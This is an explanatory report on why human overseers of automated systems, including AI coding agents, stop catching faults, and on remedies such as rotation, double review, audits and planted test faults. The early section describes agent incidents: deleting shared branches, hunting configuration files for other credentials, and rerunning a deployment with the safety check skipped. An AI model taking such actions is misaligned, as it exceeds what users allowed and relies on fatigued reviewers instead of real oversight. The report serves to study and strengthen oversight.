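# Rotating, auditing and pairing human overseers to keep their scrutiny from fading

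## Why a single reviewer's scrutiny fades, and four possible remedies

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches what the system does, checks its results, and can stop or undo them. An overseer, or reviewer, is anyone who checks, approves or rejects the system's work. Hospitals, banks, airlines and factories have long employed people to do this. People now also oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as by running commands or editing files. Reviewers of reliable systems tend to check less carefully over time. Four common staffing measures might prevent this: rotating reviewers, having two people judge the same case, auditing a sample of past decisions, and holding exercises on cases with known answers.

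Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. For a programmer who works with it all day, nearly every action to approve is harmless, such as running a test, installing a package the project already lists, or editing a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company calls this approval fatigue.

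The occasional bad action looks much like the others. In one of Anthropic's examples, which are adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. A third reran a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check. Each action is a plausible step towards what the user wanted, and a person on the two-hundredth prompt of the day could easily approve it.

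### Where people check an agent's work

With permission prompts, the reviewer judges an action before the agent takes it. The reviewer sees one step at a time, and the agent usually waits for an answer, so every minute the reviewer spends thinking delays the work.

A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before it is merged. It comes at the end of a piece of work. The reviewer can see the whole change, run it, leave it in a queue overnight or ask a colleague. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe this review as the main human gate between an agent's output and deployed software. They found that reviewers who kept reviewing agents' pull requests approved more of them and commented less.

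People also read logs of what an agent did, or tried to do, that a monitoring program or a colleague has flagged as suspicious. The reviewer has to work out whether the flag was right, and the harm may already have happened. Some systems combine live and later checks. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks each action) replaces most permission prompts. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

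### Five causes of missed faults

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watch went on, despite long training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, and report occasional irregular movements of its hand. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline during unbroken monitoring the vigilance decrement.

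*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decrement. Telling people how well they were doing had the same effect. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to stay alert may not help. Mackworth's half hour does not establish a natural limit for code-review shifts, however. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they missed many signals throughout. Code reviewers also set their own pace, which Mackworth's observers could not do.

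Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it has usually been right. In the classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. People missed far more of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency in both experts and novices, chiefly where other tasks compete for attention, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Users of AI agents nearly always have such competing tasks.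 As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, users pursue their own goals while also approving the agent's steps and judging their safety.

The word "warrants" matters in that definition because checking a dependable system less often is sensible. A rising approval rate may only mean that the agent has improved.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of one's own judgement. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, those with the aid did worse. They overlooked events that the aid had not pointed out (errors of omission), and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were correct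 (errors of commission). People who review the work of coding agents are prone to both kinds of error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input so that persuasive explanations cannot sway the verdict, but human reviewers commonly read those explanations first.

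People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on the effect in visual search, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

A hospital study found nearly the same gap among specialists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The six knew they were in a study, which may itself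 have made them more attentive, but laboratory experiments that change only the prevalence also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

Researchers disagree about why reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Both professionals and novices showed this shift. Its true size is probably somewhat smaller than the pooled estimate, because the smaller studies reported larger effects. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and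 were regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. Most of the analyses attributed the bulk of the effect to mind wandering.

The two accounts are hard to separate because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention also stops reporting faults, which can look in the data like a stricter standard for calling something a fault. The difference matters to whoever runs a review team, because wandering attention calls for breaks and shorter review sessions, while a shifted standard calls for retraining on what counts as a fault.

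Overload can weaken even an attentive reviewer's scrutiny. Agents produce actions and output faster than people can meaningfully review them, so past some point the reviewer has to skim or stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic. Some users switch on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

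These findings are about people in general, so they still apply despite the age of Mackworth's experiments and the arrival of better agents. A better agent may even make some of the effects worse, because rarer faults can lead to the low-prevalence effect and a longer track record can lead to complacency. The size of each effect may differ for reviewers of shell commands, since the studies tested people on clock hands and X-ray images.

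### What each remedy could fix

Rotation changes who does the reviewing. Within a day, a fresh reviewer can take over after a set period to counter fatigue and the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's results with rest breaks directly support this. Over weeks or months, a team can change which reviewer handles which agent or subject, so that nobody relaxes after a long run of good experiences with one system. The case for this slower rotation is more speculative. A newcomer has less reason to trust the agent, but also knows less about what normal work looks like and will encounter faults just as rarely as the previous reviewer did. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation policies that stop any one person from handling too large a share of agents' pull requests, but they did not test one.

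In double review, two people judge the same item. In a blind second review, the second person does not see the first person's verdict, and a third person or a meeting settles any disagreement, which is called arbitration. Double review suits individual blind spots, meaning faults that one person overlooks and another would notice. The mammogram study gives a rough idea of how much it might help. Of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, eight were found by at least one of the six laboratory readers and missed by at least one other. A different reader might well have caught those eight. All six readers found the other seven, so a competent reader could see them, and the conditions of ordinary work more likely explain why they were missed. A second radiologist reading under the same conditions could have missed them too. Pairing also risks social loafing, in which people make less effort because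 they share responsibility.

An audit re-checks a sample of decisions that reviewers have already made. It addresses weak incentives. A reviewer who holds up sound work hears about it the same day, while a missed fault may surface months later or never, so approving is easier. Reviewers have more reason to be careful if some of their approvals will be re-checked. Audits should therefore help with complacency and automation bias to the extent that these come from saving effort. They can do less for a reviewer who is trying hard but is tired, though telling reviewers their audit results also gives them the knowledge of performance that helped Mackworth's subjects.

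Calibration exercises, in which reviewers judge cases with known or agreed answers and receive feedback, are meant to correct drifting standards. Standards can drift in either direction. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who sort items into categories without feedback tend to widen a category as its members become rare, and begin to flag things they would once have passed. With feedback after every item, they become stricter about what belongs in the category and miss more of its members.

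The mix of cases in an exercise therefore matters. If faults were as rare as in real work and reviewers got the answer after each case, they would mostly learn that the right answer is "fine". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to counter the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory, including having two people search together, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also produced more false alarms, in which searchers flagged sound items.

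Mitchell and colleagues recommend versions of all four measures for people who oversee agents. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and reports no trial of its own.

None of the four remedies reduces the amount of material to check, so none addresses overload, and double review makes it worse. A team that spends ten minutes on each of 600 pull requests a month needs 100 hours. With two reviewers per request, it needs 200 hours, plus time for arbitration. If the staff does not grow, each reviewer has five minutes per request instead of ten. Audits and calibration sessions also take time away from first-line review, though less.

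The way to relieve overload is to send reviewers fewer items, and automatic filters do this by passing on only the records they flag. Anthropic reports that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A filter with those error rates would send a reviewer about 48 items, eight of them harmful, and the reviewer would never see the other two harmful actions. Harmful actions would make up one in six of the items reviewed instead of one in a thousand, which should reduce the overload and weaken the low-prevalence effect.

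## Measuring whether reviewers still catch faults

To find out whether rotation, double review or any other measure works, a team has to know how many faults its reviewers catch with and without it. The hit rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer catches, and the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags. A team needs both rates because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing faulty items from sound ones.

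Missed faults are hard to count because the faulty items are mixed in with the correctly approved ones, so teams tend to track what they can count, especially the approval rate.

A rising approval rate can mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is catching fewer faults. Suppose 10% of an agent's pull requests are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then approves 87.5% of all requests. A year later, the approval rate is 92%. Perhaps only 4% of the agent's requests are now faulty and the reviewer works as well as before, or perhaps the agent is as faulty as ever and the reviewer now catches only 35% of the faulty requests. Faults that slip through make up 0.8% of all requests in the first case and 6.5% in the second.

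### Approval rates and comments

Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with real code reviews. They ordered 11,429 reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced tenth. (These rates look low because many GitHub reviews only leave comments, without approving or requesting changes.) Comparing the first and second half of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

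Reviewers wrote less as well. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Some innocent explanations fit the data poorly. The typical agent pull request did not get smaller over the period, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same repositories, approval of agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. However, this comparison uses monthly totals and does not follow the same reviewers across both kinds of request.

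Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserve more trust, they may have approved more to clear a growing backlog, or they may have stopped looking closely after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour the third explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

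This evidence is weaker than it looks, because better agents would also raise approvals and leave the same reviewers with less to comment on. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, which counts against the idea that only one agent improved. But all three may have improved, since their makers updated them all in 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise in approvals came from better code.

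Review time is just as easy to misread. The median wait between the opening of an agent's pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, though a manager might mistake the longer wait for greater care.

### Confidence, activity and time

Asking reviewers how sure they are does not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks and code that visibly failed the automatic checks on two others. On the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task instead of subtracting them. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

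Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. When they had missed the defect, 79% of their ratings were 4 or 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 where participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 where they had not.

Counting the checks people made would have been equally misleading. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Many of these checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to look over its own code, could not have exposed the defect. Participants made a targeted check that exposed it in only 35 cases, for instance by entering a charge together with an equal refund. Five of those participants had the result showing the defect on their screen but did not see what it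 meant.

Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. A sharp fall in minutes per review is still a reason to investigate, provided the team counts only active time and not time in the queue. Review time makes a poor target, though, because a reviewer can meet it by leaving a window open.

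### Planting known faults

A more direct method is for a team to plant faults in the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Because the team knows where all the planted faults are, it can count misses as well as hits.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

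Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. With a sample this large, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

It is less certain how far the result applies to real work. The testers had no files of their own at risk and may have cared less than a programmer whose database is at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, because it was comparing people with its own automatic classifier, which it was about to make the default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers caught. The company set the test and published the result as an argument for the product, so other testers or commands might give a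 different gap between people and the classifier.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Each tester met one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and might have approved the dangerous command at any point. Giving each tester several dangerous commands, at random points, could separate this effect from a real loss of attention.

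Records of real use cannot measure how often reviewers catch faults, because nobody knows how many of the prompts deserved a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not simply approve everything. But neither figure measures how many faults users catch or miss, since the approved prompts may have deserved approval and users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another.

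Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts its testers refused. That number matters because a change that helps reviewers catch unsafe requests can also make them refuse more legitimate ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. Another group, who saw the user's original restriction beside a statement of what the agent's steps would add up to, approved 24% of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the legitimate ones.

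When half of all requests are unsafe, the fuller display is plainly worthwhile despite the extra wrongful refusals. If only ten requests in 10,000 were unsafe and the same rates held, it would stop about three more unsafe requests and hold up about 580 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action would do. A team that records only hits would miss the increase in wrongful refusals, though that increase, from 10 to 17 out of 120, may be due to chance.

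### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have routinely planted faults for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag while a security screener is inspecting it. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The system logs every hit and miss. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold.

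Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners. To see whether catching fakes is related to catching real threats, they compared the records with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who caught a larger share of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. A screener's odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the hit rate on fakes.

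However, screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real faults get through.

Hit rates on the fakes also rose during the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the library of fakes. The library held about a thousand images per type of machine, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Once most people score above 90%, the test hardly distinguishes good screeners from very good ones, so the researchers advise airports to replace the easiest fakes as average scores approach that level.

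An airport can also use a continuous record to track performance within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, mentions a study of such data in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### How many planted faults a team needs

A hit rate from a handful of planted faults is mostly luck. If a team's reviewers declined as steeply as Anthropic's testers appeared to, from 17% to 5%, the team would expect them to catch three or four of 20 planted faults in the first period and one of 20 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

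A standard formula gives the number of planted faults, n, that each period requires. With p₁ and p₂ as the two hit rates,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none. For a fall from 17% to 5%, the bracket comes to 0.1886 and the squared difference to 0.0144, so each period needs about 103 planted faults, and detecting a smaller change takes many more.

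| Fall in hit rate | Planted faults needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | about 100 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |

The same numbers apply when comparing two groups, such as reviewers who rotate and reviewers who stay with one agent. They are minimums, because the formula treats every planted fault as a separate trial of equal difficulty. Real faults vary widely. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time on the billing task and 8% of the time on another. If a team planted easy faults in spring and hard ones in autumn, its hit rate would fall even though its reviewers worked as before. Drawing the faults for both periods at random from one pool avoids this.

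How long it takes to collect 100 results depends on the kind of review. If ten people each answer 200 permission prompts a day and 1% of the prompts are planted, the team produces 20 results a day and reaches 100 in a working week. Collecting 100 results for just one of those people would take ten weeks. A team of ten that reviews 600 pull requests a month, with 3% planted, gets only 18 results a month, so it needs almost six months to collect 100 for a single period.

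Judging individuals takes longer still. Buser and colleagues express the precision of a screener's score as its reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from skill rather than luck. When the fakes were hard enough, about 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and this took 214 fakes on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

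Airport screeners see enough bags for this to be feasible. At the airport in the study, each screener encountered an average of 345 fakes in half a year. A code reviewer in the team of ten would encounter about 22 planted faults a year, so reaching 214 would take almost ten years. The exact number needed would differ for code, because it depends on how much reviewers vary in skill. But a team of that size can realistically measure only whether its review process remains effective, and it cannot fairly rank its members.

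### Recognisable fakes

Planting faults to test reviewers doesn't work if they can tell the planted faults from real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, began slipping invented cases into its analysts' work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that by the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. Sometimes they noticed that the handwriting on the form was neater than they expected from a police officer. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. Another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would put their hands.

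The staff who prepared the cases started writing more messily or with their non-dominant hand, and obtained real seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. The laboratory also gives a coffee-shop gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a test, and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. This is how it learns what made a test recognisable, but Hundl and colleagues concede that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. They estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

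The Houston analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. That is reassuring about the laboratory, but a test that everyone passes cannot show whether a staffing change has improved anyone's performance.

Flaws in the fake threats that airports project into X-ray images can also make them easier to spot. In about one image in six, the fake lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images with projected threats and found that misaligned threats were easier to catch. Without them, the airport's hit rate would be only about one percentage point lower. When the researchers left out fakes in uncluttered bags, detection was about ten points lower, and a real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Likewise, a team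 that planted a defect in a ten-line code change would learn little about its reviewers' chances of finding one in a change of 900 lines.

### Harm from a planted fault

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage at Poprad airport to test a sniffer dog. The dog found them. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, the handler removed one batch, was called to another job before removing the second, and forgot to go back. RTÉ's *Slovakian police apologise over explosives* reports that the passenger, an electrician, flew to Dublin and unknowingly took the explosives to his flat.

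In software, a company could ship a planted security hole that a reviewer mistakenly approved. Safe designs ensure that a missed fault has no effect. Threat image projection alters only the picture of the bag, and Anthropic's test altered only the text of the prompt. Evans and colleagues slipped known mammograms into a hospital's workload under fictitious names and blocked official reports on them. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding then learned that the case was a test. A planted pull request needs a similar block on merging, whatever the reviewer decides.

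Reviewers may also come to expect only fakes. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. Someone overseeing an agent could make the same mistake and approve a real attempt to delete a database, thinking it is probably another drill. Airports counter this expectation with covert tests that use physical objects.

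### A changed fault rate

Planting faults makes them more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. A test with planted faults can therefore overstate how well reviewers perform in their ordinary work, as the laboratory session in the mammogram study would have done for the radiologists.

Experiments with AI agents may also overstate how many faults reviewers would catch in daily use, because they include so many faults. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were unsafe, people with a plain prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's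 testers, who met only one dangerous command per session, blocked it 13.6% of the time. The people, tasks and faults all differed, so the fault rate cannot account for the whole gap, but a study in which more than a third of the actions were bad is weak evidence that reviewers would catch 60% of faults in daily use.

Evans and colleagues kept the distortion small by adding their cases slowly. The share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Adding cases slowly also means that results take longer to collect. At one planted fault per hundred items, a team must review 10,000 items to get 100 results.

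Planting fakes changes how screeners perform, and airports use this effect deliberately. They show screeners far more fake bombs than any airport will ever encounter real ones, partly to measure how many the screeners catch and partly to keep them used to finding something. The recorded hit rate applies to screeners who expect fakes, so it is accurate only while the fakes continue. A team that plants faults for a month and then stops learns how its reviewers performed that month, but they may catch fewer faults afterwards.

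Timing matters too. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a rough indication at best. If the pattern holds, catching a planted fault will make a reviewer more alert on the next item, and a team that plants faults in clusters will overestimate how many its reviewers normally catch.

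## Limiting time on duty and handing over to a fresh reviewer

A team can relieve its reviewers during the working day, before tiredness or a wandering mind lowers the share of faults they catch. It has to decide how long each person reviews without stopping, how long breaks last, whether people rest or do other work during them, and how the next reviewer takes over. Practice in other fields varies widely. US air traffic controllers work for up to two hours at a stretch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuously reviewing X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. The specialists who read mammograms for England's breast screening programme largely decide for themselves when to stop.

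Shorter spells need more staff and more handovers. Keeping one seat occupied for eight hours takes seven handovers if people change every hour, and 23 if they change every 20 minutes. If everyone has ten minutes off after each spell, covering the seat takes the equivalent of 1.17 people with hourly changes and 1.5 with changes every 20 minutes. Less staff time is lost if people can do other useful work between spells.

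### A relief briefing in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers follow a formal handover procedure because aircraft keep moving while one controller takes over from another. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) describes how the procedure works at the US centres that direct aircraft between airports.

The incoming controller first previews the position by reading the latest notices for the area, scanning the radar display and flight data, and watching the outgoing controller work. The outgoing controller then goes through a checklist in a spoken briefing, which the facility records. The checklist includes aircraft in holding patterns, aircraft released for departure that have not taken off, and agreements with other controllers.

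While listening to the briefing, the incoming controller should work out what the outgoing controller was planning and where that plan leads. If this reveals a conflict that the briefing left out, the two decide whether to resolve it before or after the handover. The incoming controller then signs on and takes responsibility for the traffic. The outgoing controller stays to check that all is well, usually for less than 30 seconds.

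A controller taking over can hear every item on the checklist and still be unprepared. Bailey and colleagues warn that someone who has often worked the same airspace may rely on a general feel for it and never grasp the outgoing controller's plan. If that plan included turning an aircraft within the next ten minutes, the new controller may not know to do it.

Someone taking over a running AI agent needs to know which approved commands the agent has not finished running, just as an air traffic controller taking over a position needs to know which aircraft have been released but are not yet airborne. The new reviewer also needs to know what the user has forbidden, what the agent is working towards, and whether anything looked odd but did not justify a stop. The next permission prompt shows only a single step, so it leaves most of this out. With pull requests, a team can avoid the problem by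 changing reviewers between requests, so that nobody takes over a partly reviewed change.

### Errors soon after a handover

For decades, US air traffic control records seemed to show that handovers were dangerous. The records cover operational errors, mostly cases in which a controller let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006) reviewed 45 years of research and found that a large share of errors consistently came in the first 20 minutes after a controller took over. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often responded by trying to improve relief briefings. Schroeder and colleagues counted 222 initiatives to reduce errors between 1986 and 2005, with so little systematic follow-up that nobody could tell which had worked.

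Labour agreements had kept researchers from seeing records of how long air traffic controllers stay on duty when nothing goes wrong. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, obtained these records for six busy centres in 2006. They covered almost 1.4 million spells of duty, during which controllers made 290 errors. Of these errors, 52 occurred in the first ten minutes of a spell, more than in any later ten-minute interval.

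But few spells on duty lasted more than 80 minutes, so fewer errors could occur in the later intervals. Controllers spent an average of 55 minutes on duty. Bailey calculated the risk in each ten-minute interval by dividing the number of errors by the number of spells still running when it began. The table gives six of the intervals.

| Minutes on duty | Errors | Spells still running | Errors per 100,000 |
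|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 80–90 | 6 | 257,452 | 2.3 |
| 110–120 | 4 | 66,204 | 6.0 |

The risk of an error was about 0.004% in the first ten minutes, which is ordinary, and about 0.005% in the ten minutes after the first hour. Many errors happen early mostly because more people are on duty then.

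Bailey wondered whether the peak after an hour might reflect mental fatigue, but cautioned that there was too little data to say so. At the rate of the first ten minutes, that interval would be expected to have 19 errors instead of 26, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The rate in the last row is based on only four errors.

The division also counts people who signed off partway through an interval as having worked all of it, which makes the later intervals look slightly safer than they were. Counting each of them as half an interval gives about 3.9 errors per 100,000 intervals in the first hour and 4.7 in the second. With only 58 errors in the second hour, that difference could also be due to chance.

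Two hours on duty could still be harmful despite the nearly flat risk, because nobody assigned controllers to long or short spells at random. If supervisors relieve people sooner when traffic is heavy, the longest spells will tend to be quiet, which would hide an effect of fatigue.

Bailey and colleagues found in 2008 that investigators seldom named the briefings as a contributing factor in errors from the first ten minutes. This fits the exposure effect, but it is weak evidence that the briefings were good, because investigators could check from the recording whether the outgoing controller had covered every topic but not whether the incoming controller had understood the traffic.

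### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined, among other things, how the control tower had used its staff. Wilson (2026) presented the findings at the board's January 2026 meeting in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, set out the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

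One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, a job the tower could have split between two people. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He had considered asking for a split, but then a helicopter left the area and he did not ask. About 90 seconds before the collision, his traffic rose again to 12 aircraft. The NTSB concluded that combining the two positions had increased his workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic. It also found that the tower had enough staff to separate them.

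The tower's supervisor was responsible for that decision. He had been supervising for more than two hours and had worked various positions for over four. He said afterwards that no split was needed because they had only one helicopter at a time, but there had been five at once. The NTSB judged that he was probably less alert because of his long time on position and his complacency. Under the controllers' union agreement, nobody should have to work more than two hours without a break, and towers enforce this strictly, but the agreement does not cover supervisors. The board recommended that the FAA limit supervisors' time on position as well.

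The accident is weak evidence for time limits. Nobody measured the supervisor's alertness, so the NTSB inferred it from his hours, from what he failed to notice, and from research such as a 1989 simulator study in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes. The board also found problems with the helicopter routes and with the tower's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, so a fresh supervisor might not have prevented the collision. As with the controllers' errors, we also cannot tell how much this long spell added to the risk without knowing how many supervisors work past two hours on evenings when nothing happens.

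The accident is more useful as an example of how relief can fail. The rule on breaks did not cover the person who decided when others needed help, and the controller who needed help did not ask for it. A team that relies on reviewers to ask for relief should expect some of the busiest to ask too late or not at all.

### Long spells in breast screening

In English breast screening, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If readers become less attentive during a batch and both start at the same end, both will be least attentive for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the two readers worked through the batch in opposite orders, so that one saw early the women whom the other saw late.

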